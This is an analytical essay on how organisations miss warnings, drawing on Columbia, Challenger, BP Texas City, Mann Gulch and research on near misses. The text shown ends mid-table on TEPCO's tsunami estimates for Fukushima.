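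Each correction had a technical argument behind it and made the answer less alarming. Dunbar and Garud think the engineers made the corrections because they were especially careful to rule out a false alarm, believing that managers wanted positive proof of danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggests a simpler contributing cause, NASA's long-standing belief that foam could not damage the panels. The engineers concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety problem. By 26 January even Rocha was more comfortable with it, after Boeing's analysts told him they were confident in their work.

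When a problem was classed as an In-Flight Anomaly, the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. Once managers treated the strike on Columbia as familiar, the burden of proof shifted to the people who were worried about it. There is some reason to make people justify an interruption, because a flight team cannot act on every fear. But it makes little sense to demand proof of damage before looking for it, and the engineers were asking only for a photograph, which would have taken some time and disrupted some experiments without ending the flight.

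### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour, hierarchy and specialisation keep relevant knowledge from decision-makers without anyone hiding it.

In Columbia's case, specialisation affected whose opinion managers trusted. Calvin Schomburg, whom they regarded as an expert on the heat protection system, told them that any damage would only need repairs after landing. He knew about tiles but was not an expert on the leading-edge panels, which early analysis showed the foam might have hit. Managers did not distinguish tile damage from panel damage, so they applied his reassurance to both.

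The engineers' message got shorter as it moved up the hierarchy. On 24 January the assessment team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight, in front of so many engineers that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far beyond the data behind it. An hour later McCormack summarised their work aloud to the Mission Management Team, without their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but only after saying that the analysis showed no potential for a burn-through. Ham mostly asked whether the damage would mean anything more than repairs. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

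Rank also discouraged people from raising concerns outside the usual channels. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal to obtain pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

However, Ham did receive some of the most important knowledge. On 22 January she asked colleagues by e-mail whether they could say that foam was too light to do dangerous damage. Austin replied that afternoon with a capitalised "NO", writing that foam damage could lead to structural failure during re-entry and listing the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. Ham had ended the request for pictures several hours earlier, and nobody reopened it, although re-entry was still ten days away.

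Dunbar and Garud nevertheless resist blaming individuals. In their account, NASA judged its work by two standards, safety and the schedule, and each had its own groups, measures and procedures. The photo analysts and the assessment team saw a possible threat to the crew. The Mission Management Team, relying on past classifications, saw a repair that might delay the next flight. Nobody acted because the two groups never settled which kind of event it was. The accident investigators were harsher, writing that managers "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications". Austin's e-mail is hard to reconcile with either account, because Ham had just asked the question, which suggests some interest, and the organisation's structure does not seem to have kept the answer from her.

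### Threat rigidity

Pressure may make this filtering worse. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in much the same way. Amabile and Conti (1999) describe a threat in this sense as a situation in which people perceive "impending negative or harmful consequences for their vital interests". Attention narrows, information comes through fewer channels, and control moves to fewer people higher up. These changes push people towards the response they know best, which may help if they have met the threat before but can do harm in a crisis that is new to them.

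The 1981 paper based this argument on existing studies, including experiments on stress, and did not test it on new data. Later evidence supports the theory less strongly than its popularity suggests. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and found that researchers had not faithfully followed the theory's assumptions and core arguments. They concluded that it is still unclear which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Other researchers have found that threat can prompt organisations to change.

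Laboratory evidence on individuals is also mixed. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Laycock found that people made worse decisions under threat but were less likely to stick with a given choice, the opposite of what rigidity would predict. In another task, threatened participants responded more to feedback but also relied more on what they currently believed. Because the experiments tested individuals, the results are little evidence of whether organisations centralise control. *Reexamining threat rigidity* argues that crew training and the principles of high-reliability organisations can reduce the effect, which would mean it is not inevitable.

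Columbia is not good evidence for the thesis either. The managers were under schedule pressure, and Ham stopped requests that had not come through her. But NASA's rules about who could ask the military for pictures were already in place, and the managers did not behave as if they felt threatened by the foam. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day during a flight, but it met only five times in Columbia's 16 days. Ordinary working conditions at NASA seem to have been enough to produce the filtering.

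### Texas City, 2005

At about 1.20 p.m. on 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. According to *Accident*, the CSB's case page, staff were restarting a hydrocarbon processing unit when a distillation tower overfilled and its pressure rose too high. The liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, then erupted from its vent stack and formed a cloud of flammable vapour. All the dead were in or near work trailers. The CSB found that some of these trailers stood as little as 121 feet from the drum.

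Investigators examined the unit's 16 previous start-ups from 2000 onward and found that pressure in the tower had reached at least double the normal level in eight of them, EHS Today reported. BP had not investigated the abnormal start-ups. According to Reliable Plant's summary of the CSB's final report, high liquid levels and pressures, wild swings in level and departures from procedure were the norm in almost all the start-ups since 2000.

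The CSB could count these abnormal start-ups years later, so evidence that something was wrong had apparently survived. But the refinery had no step that required someone to explain an abnormal start-up. When a start-up ended with the unit running and nobody hurt, operators had done their job. If almost every start-up was abnormal, they also had little reason to think any particular one was worth reporting.

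ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the CSB's finding that "most attention was focused on the injury rate" while process safety management had serious deficiencies. Process safety means keeping hazardous materials inside the equipment. The injury rate mostly reflects more common accidents, such as falls and cuts. Managers can lower it with better footwear, handrails and training, but these measures don't prevent a tower from overfilling. The injury rate also leaves out near misses in which nobody is hurt, such as a tower reaching double its normal pressure without leaking.

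Even deaths can go unnoticed in an injury rate. The refinery had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, fewer than one a year, so a manager could see several quarters without a death and conclude that the site was improving. The injury rate was a reasonable measure of personal safety, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about explosions. ICIS reports a fear that companies across the American process industry were making the same mistake.

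The inquiries had different tasks. The CSB's was its largest to date, with 370 witnesses and more than 30,000 documents. The 11-member Baker Panel examined safety at BP's American refineries. It was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion, as CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* explains. One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP's corporate board should closely monitor safety performance at the company's sites. BP's own investigation, described in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006), named four critical factors. One was start-up procedures and how staff applied their knowledge and skills. Two others were the siting of the trailers and the design of the blowdown stack.

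Safety measures that missed the hazard probably explain only part of the explosion, since the CSB also blamed cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*, BP considered connecting the tower to a flare in 2002, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but decided against it. Some managers therefore knew at least that a safer arrangement existed. A reassuring injury rate may have made it easier to reject, but without evidence of what they discussed, this is a guess.

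### When a routine reveals an anomaly

Routines also help organisations notice anomalies, so these cases don't show that organisations should have fewer of them. Without a standard, nothing counts as a deviation. The CSB could call start-ups abnormal only because the tower had a normal range. Photo analysts at NASA saw the strike on Columbia because they routinely reviewed the film of every launch.

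NASA's routines sometimes caught problems with foam. After a Columbia flight in November 1997, inspectors counted 308 hits on the orbiter, 109 of them larger than an inch. They compared the damage with records from 71 similar flights and classified it as out-of-family. This led to an investigation, which traced the unusually early shedding of popcorn-sized pieces to a change in the chemical NASA used to make the foam. Recognising the pattern required years of consistent counting and a rule for deciding when a count was too high.

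Organisations can miss anomalies in material they have already collected. Two of the seven bipod losses, in 1992 and 1994, went undetected until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to look through its old film. NASA had had the pictures for about a decade, but apparently nobody had the job of searching them for that fault.

The In-Flight Anomaly process was useful because it required someone to answer a question before the next launch. It became much less effective when people could close an anomaly by repairing the damage, or avoid opening one by calling it an action. A better rule would have kept the anomaly open until NASA understood the cause or had tested what the foam could do, and would not have treated a familiar problem as an understood one. The accident investigators also noticed that NASA reviewed its hazard analyses when it changed a design or replaced a component,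 but had no process for updating them when something went wrong in flight.

Who chooses the category also matters. At NASA, the managers who could have activated a Tiger Team were also responsible for the schedule that an investigation might upset. Dunbar and Garud contrast this with how NUMMI, an American car plant, switched its production line between models. Before the change began, its managers appointed a team from all the departments involved, and they kept it in place until the end, so nobody had to prove that a problem was serious before the team could look at it.

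Such a team costs money, and more sensitive rules produce more alarms. NASA had documented 5,396 hazards on the shuttle and placed 4,222 of them in its most critical categories. With about four in five hazards labelled critical, the label gave engineers little help in deciding what to examine first. A car plant can also predict when its line will change and roughly what trouble to expect, whereas a shuttle programme or a refinery would need its team all the time, through long periods when most of the anomalies it examined turned out to be harmless.

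## How does surviving a near miss make a hazard seem normal?

When most anomalies turn out to be harmless, people come to expect the next one to be harmless too. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can strengthen this expectation even when it was a sign of danger. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this gradual process, in which people come to accept a departure from the expected standard as normal. She developed the idea by studying the Challenger space shuttle accident of 28 January 1986, which killed all seven crew members.

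Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes a sequence that NASA repeated many times. Inspectors found damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers reviewed it and formally recorded the risk as acceptable. The next shuttle flew and came back. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging later damage, so a slightly worse finding looked like a small step from normal. Nobody ever had to make a single decision about whether to go from accepting no damage to accepting serious damage.

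### A joint that opened when it should have closed

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from both rings. Similar rings sealed the nozzle joint. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

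In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The designers had predicted that the metal parts of the joint would press together, but the parts bent apart, which loosened their squeeze on the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, which was in charge of the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the test showed a serious problem.

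By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint from "1R", a critical part with a backup, to "1", a critical part without one. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in almost every case. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had".

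### The damage, flight by flight

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights. The Rogers Commission's list of anomalies shows heat or damage at the O-rings of a field or nozzle joint on 14 of the 23: two of the first eight and 12 of the 15 from February 1984 onward. The flights below did the most to change what people regarded as acceptable.

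| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 inches eroded from a primary ring in a field joint | Did not report it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated a maximum possible erosion and accepted that more would occur |
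| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints; heat on a secondary ring for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | 0.171 inches eroded from a primary ring in a nozzle joint, which never sealed; 0.032 inches from the secondary | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for each later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints; nozzle erosion | Did not mention it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight |
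| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Launched Challenger 16 days later |

The original standard allowed no erosion of the shuttle's O-rings. After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, about 5 per cent more than that maximum, so reviewers concluded that erosion was no reason to stop flying.

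The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect any crack. He added that the formula for erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, in which some points were twice the predicted value.

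The April 1985 flight contradicted the prediction. The limit of 0.090 inches assumed that the primary ring would seal, and on this flight the ring never did. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed the launch constraint, which under NASA's definition held until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later asked him why he had not done the same for the field joints, since their safety rested on the same kind of analysis. Mulloy answered that the nozzle failure had its own explanation. Crews checked each seal before launch by pumping air into the joint, and at 100 psi the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Crews would now test the nozzle at 200 psi, as they already did with the field joints.

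But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As crews raised the nozzle test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 psi, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew about this and accepted it in return for a more reliable check. Their precaution was therefore causing some of the damage they were learning to regard as normal, an example of what Weick called enactment.

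In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of the erosion problems. Their summary called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but also stated that it was safe to continue flying. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to take the problems off its tracking list, although engineers were still looking for a remedy. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's list showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy testified was an error.

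### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F for the launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, because cold rubber is stiff. In bench tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

That evening the engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F, because no shuttle had flown at a lower temperature. The 53°F flight had produced the worst blow-by (hot gas escaping past the primary ring) yet seen in a field joint, so even the engineers who opposed the launch were using a near miss as the limit of safe experience. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned his managers in July that a failed joint could kill a crew, argued that cold would slow the ring's movement into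 the gap. When NASA's staff asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Someone pointed out that the October flight had also had blow-by, at 75°F.

According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said the data did not change the existing reasons for flying. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and their discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

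Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Seventeen years later, the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia also had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

### The flights missing from the comparison

During the conference, managers compared temperatures only across flights with damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so the October flight seemed to refute Boisjoly. But to tell whether cold made damage more likely, the managers also needed to include the flights without damage.

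The Rogers Commission included flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. These figures count only damage to field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. One of the 20 flights couldn't be inspected because its boosters sank, which leaves three of 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

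Field-joint damage was more common on cold flights even among the 15 flights made after crews raised the leak-check pressure to 200 psi. It occurred on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. All four cold flights came after the change, so the higher pressure might otherwise have explained their damage. The pattern is weaker when nozzle joints are counted as well. Ten of the 19 warmer flights then had heat or damage, and chance alone would put all four cold flights in the damaged group about one time in nine. An analyst who pooled all the joints would have found only weak evidence of a link with cold.

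The commission concluded that below 65°F damage was "almost a certainty". Four flights are too few to support that, since a true damage rate of 50 per cent would produce four out of four about one time in 16. None of the damaged joints had failed, and the complete comparison could not have proved that Challenger's joint would fail at 31°F, its estimated temperature at launch. But it would have given the managers a reason to think temperature mattered when they were about to launch with the joint 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

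### Mistake, rule-breaking or gamble

In normalisation of deviance, people change the standard itself through approved procedures and sincerely think that what they are doing is safe. This differs from rule-breaking, in which people knowingly depart from the standard, and from gambling, in which they think disaster is a real possibility but go ahead for some gain.

Many people read Challenger as a gamble. Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's work calls this reading "amoral calculation", in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Boisjoly testified that he felt management was under a lot of pressure to launch. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The phrase "should have known" leaves open that the managers were honestly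 wrong rather than gambling, which is close to what Vaughan argues.

Vaughan's evidence came from documents written in the years before the accident. According to Psych Safety, she found that nobody had broken rules or knowingly risked lives. Astronomy reports that NASA's staff had followed every prescribed procedure, and Columbia Magazine adds that their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Much like Starbuck and Milliken, Vaughan argued in a later paper, *System Effects*, that erosion was one anomaly among many and stood out only after the accident.

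The record mostly supports her account of what people believed. Testimony after a disaster is self-serving, but the same confidence appears in earlier documents, including the August 1985 briefing that Thiokol helped to write. Boisjoly himself said that tests of the secondary ring's first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. A knowing gamble would also have made little sense, since losing a shuttle would delay the programme far longer than waiting for a warmer day.

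The claim that nobody broke any rules is harder to accept. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so. An 18-page analysis of the damage on the coldest flight had shrunk to one page, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review. Structural secrecy may explain some of this without anyone having meant to hide anything.

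Vaughan's account also allows for schedule pressure. In an interview with Times Higher Education, she described outside pressures trickling down through an organisation "in very subtle and insidious ways". Pressure can change how much proof people ask for, even when they sincerely believe the answer they reach. Her account explains the years of small steps better than the night before the launch, when the contractor's engineers recommended in writing against launching and managers could go ahead only by rejecting that advice.

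Feynman found similar reasoning in another part of the shuttle, which suggests the problem extended beyond a few booster managers. Turbine blades in the main engines' high-pressure fuel pumps were cracking. The original rule certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failure. After cracks appeared at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which left no safety factor. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman accepted that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem, but asked how anyone knew they would always grow slowly enough.

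### What 24 safe flights can show

Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Only a very long run of successes can support such a figure. If every flight has the same chance of loss, *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. So 24 flights without a loss are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a loss rate of up to about 12 per cent per flight.

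| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| About 12 in 100 | 5% |

The shuttle's record was likely under both the managers' estimate and the engineers' estimate, so it should have shifted the odds towards the managers by a factor of only about 1.3. Ruling out a risk worse than 1 in 100,000 per flight with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. The calculation assumes that every flight is alike, but a launch at 31°F was much colder than the earlier ones.

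Better evidence came from earlier solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure on each flight was about double the rate for a single rocket. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

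### When a near miss should raise or lower the estimate

Counting shuttle flights only as safe or lost ignores the evidence from damaged O-rings on flights that returned safely. The chance of disaster is the chance that trouble starts multiplied by the chance that it then becomes a disaster. A near miss suggests that trouble starts more often than people thought, if they had not expected it, and that it becomes a disaster less often than they feared.

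An example with invented numbers shows how these can combine. Suppose engineers initially think that gas will damage a field joint on one flight in 1,000, and that such damage will destroy the shuttle half the time. The estimated risk of losing the shuttle is then 1 in 2,000 per flight. They then see damage on seven of 23 flights, but every joint holds and no shuttle is lost. Using a simple rule that adds one imaginary survival and one imaginary loss to the record, the seven survivals lower the estimated chance that damage destroys the shuttle from one in two to about one in nine. But the estimated chance of damage has risen from one in 1,000 to about three in ten. The estimated risk of losing the shuttle is now roughly 1 in 30 per flight, almost 70 times the original estimate.

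The estimated risk should fall after a near miss if the problem was expected and a dependable safeguard stopped it. If a plant already expects its main pump to fail twice a year, each successful start of the backup pump is a reason to trust the backup more. This evidence is weaker when conditions differ, so ten successful starts in summer do not show that the backup will start in a frost.

Surviving a near miss is little reason to feel safe if luck prevented the harm. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* mentions a house that escaped a mudslide because trees happened to stand in the right places. The escape is no evidence of the house's strength, and the next slide may take a different path. But it does show that mudslides reach the area, so anyone who did not know this before should now be more worried.

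### How people respond to near misses

Experiments suggest that people often take near misses as reassurance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. They asked students and NASA managers and contractors to judge a project manager whose decisions had led to different outcomes. *Management Insights* (2008), a digest in the same journal, reports that participants judged the manager more favourably, and more deserving of promotion, after a near miss than when the same decisions ended in failure. The outcomes differed by chance, so an organisation that promotes people this way will give more authority to some who took bad risks and were lucky.

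In another experiment, participants ran a simulated mission day by day and were given estimates of possible wheel damage. The student participants also received payoffs that depended on the result. Dillon and Tinsley's screenshots show that everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Because the groups differed only in that paragraph, the experiment is good evidence that the near-miss information changed people's choices. It does not by itself show that the change was a mistake, since surviving earlier trouble can sometimes be a sign that the risk is lower.

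How people describe a near miss to themselves seems to affect how they respond to it. Using scenarios such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss could produce either complacency or action. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur then underestimated the danger and took more risk. Someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost happened has a reason to take precautions.

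Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, reported four further studies linking the effect to neglect of base rates, meaning how often something happens in general. People who think about an event in concrete detail give more weight to the particular case and less to the overall rate. This complicates accident prevention because engineers investigating a near miss have to study it in detail. They may need someone else to track how often such events happen.

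Scenarios like these are much simpler than a launch decision, and participants in a simulation risk no lives. But the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes a similar pattern in ordinary work. He writes that every nurse has seen lapses in infection control that infected nobody. Too often, he thinks, nurses conclude that infection control is forgiving, which becomes dangerous when a less forgiving disease such as Ebola arrives.

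### Which near misses airlines learn from

Researchers can test this outside the laboratory by studying airlines, because airlines record many incidents and have few accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, examined whether American commercial airlines became safer after different kinds of experience. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the signs of risk were obvious.

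Airlines paid more attention to the kinds of near miss that had caused accidents before. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples. Airlines paid less attention to events that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have stopped. Peter Madsen nevertheless said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

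The study was observational, so it cannot fully rule out explanations other than a failure to learn. Some kinds of near miss may be easier to prevent than others, and it is sensible to look first at a kind that has a history of accidents. But the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the other kinds are harmless. If 24 aircraft have rolled where they should not have and none has hit anything, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 12 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle. O-ring erosion had not caused an accident before 28 January 1986 either. Madsen and his co-authors advise airlines to look again at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become frequent.

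## How does an organisation's picture of itself decide which warnings count?

A long run without accidents can change how people see their organisation as well as how they see a hazard. By August 1949 the US Forest Service had used smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote forest, for a decade without a death. According to *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993), the service was extremely proud of them, and the deaths of 13 men in one fire that month were a severe blow.

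In 1985, Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined organisational identity as what members take to be central, lasting and distinctive about their organisation. Researchers have since argued over whether identity consists of what members believe or what the organisation officially claims to be. The distinction matters for warnings because a company can advertise its safety while its engineers worry, and the official claim can change how they read the evidence only if they believe it.

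Suppose an inspector finds a cracked valve. Maintenance staff replace it, and everyone thinks of the plant as they did before. Now suppose the inspector reports that a foreseeable flood would disable every safety system on the site. Anyone who accepts this has to accept that the designers, the managers who approved the design, and the staff who told the neighbours not to worry were all wrong, and might have been wrong about other things too. People may therefore demand more proof of the flood risk than of the crack, even when the evidence for both is equally good.

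In *Organizational Identity and Learning*, Andrew Brown and Ken Starkey (2000) drew on psychoanalysis to argue that members protect their organisation's self-esteem much as individuals protect their own, and that this is one reason organisations fail to learn. They listed five defences: denial, rationalisation, idealisation, fantasy and symbolisation. In rationalisation, people find a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. In idealisation, they overrate a leader, a method or the organisation itself and overlook their faults.

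Their article is theoretical and does not test the idea on new data. An organisation also has no mind of its own, so any defence of its self-image has to work through its members, who may care more about their jobs. Some case studies do find similar behaviour. *Public Sector Organizational Failure* used testimony from a public inquiry into a British hospital where standards fell and an unacceptable number of patients died. It describes a "narrative of silence" that let staff justify increasingly serious failings.

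Identity can also push people to act. For *Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich interviewed employees of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey about homeless people living in its bus terminal and other buildings. The employees thought of the authority as a professional, technical organisation, so at first they saw homelessness as a police matter rather than their own responsibility. When bad publicity threatened the authority's reputation, that same professional pride pushed managers to do more about it.

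### Mann Gulch, 1949

The best-known argument about identity and sensemaking concerns the crew that fought a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers landed near the fire, and a local fire guard, James Harrison, joined them. Their radio broke in the drop. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, sent the crew down the gulch towards the Missouri River, where they could attack the fire from a safer side. At about 5.45 p.m. they found that the fire had crossed the gulch ahead of them, and they turned back uphill.

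Some minutes later Dodge told the men to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and shouted at them to lie down in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. None of them did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, got through a gap in the rocks to the top of the ridge.

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argued that the Mann Gulch smokejumpers expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. They reinforced this expectation in one another. Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat and another man was taking photographs, which the crew took as signs that the fire wasn't serious. As the fire grew, less and less of what they saw made sense to them.

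The crew's structure was weakening too. Dodge had gone ahead to scout and left his deputy, William Hellman, to lead, so nobody was at the back repeating orders and checking that the men understood them. The order to drop tools then took away what Weick called the men's reason for being there. He imagined each of them asking, "If I am no longer a firefighter, then who am I?" They stopped being a crew, so they no longer heard Dodge's last order as an order. Weick called this a "cosmology episode", in which people lose their sense of what is happening and their means of rebuilding it at once. He noted that the three survivors had kept some sense of a group. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and Dodge kept trying to save his men.

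Weick's main source was Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and critics have accused him of misreading it. The writing consultant Thomas Basbøll, in *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), points out that smokejumpers of the time called every fire a ten o'clock fire. According to Maclean, the men had also given up hope of finishing by morning before they were in danger, and the fire blew up where they could not see it. This undermines the claim that they stubbornly misjudged this fire. But the habit of calling every fire a ten o'clock fire suggests that confidence was part of how smokejumpers saw their job, and Weick wrote elsewhere in his article that they believed all fires were ten o'clock fires.

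In an earlier post, *Hang On to Your Tools?* (2009), Basbøll found that Weick had contradicted himself about the tools. In 1993 Weick argued that the firefighters at Mann Gulch had lost their identity as a crew because they dropped their tools. In 1996 he wrote that firefighters there had died because they failed to drop them and could not run fast enough. The physical evidence favours the 1993 version of events, since the official report placed all the tools within a circle 100 feet across. Rothermel infers that the crew was still together at that point.

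The crew may not have disintegrated even after that. In *On the Making of Sense in Sensemaking*, Introna (2018) quotes Dodge's testimony that when he stopped to light his fire, his men were with him or very close and "no stampeding was occurring". Introna argues that the men still understood their situation, but differently from Dodge. Sallee testified that their instructors had taught them a fire slows down at the top of a ridge, and the ridge looked close. Rumsey remembered thinking the escape fire was a good idea, but he kept thinking about the ridge. Dodge, who was older and more experienced, did not believe he could outrun the fire.

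Rothermel, a fire scientist, reconstructed the men's race against the fire from the terrain, the weather and the survivors' accounts. After dropping their tools, the men covered about 360 feet a minute up a steep slope, while the fire moved at 360 to 610 feet a minute. The slowest men died about three minutes after dropping their tools. These figures are estimates, but they make it unlikely that a crisis of identity determined who survived. The men had never been taught to light an escape fire, which is enough to explain why they did not recognise one. Weick's account is better read as a hypothesis about why people might reject an order that contradicts their role than as an established explanation of these deaths.

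### Tokyo Electric Power and the tsunami estimates

Identity has more time to affect decisions in a large company. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled nearly all of its safety equipment, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) describes most of the estimates and warnings below. Heights are measured from a local reference level near the sea surface.

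| Date | Estimate or warning | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 metres, the height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | Used it as the design limit |
| February 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised pumps and made buildings watertight |
| July 2002 | A government body said a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | Left the question to the society's research on tsunami probabilities |
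| December 2004 | A magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami that flooded seawater pumps at a nuclear plant in Madras, India | Took no concrete measures |
| 2006 | A trainee studied what higher waves would do to Unit 5 and how to protect it | Did not seriously evaluate the ideas |
| 2008 | 15.7 metres, in a trial calculation | Asked the society for more study |

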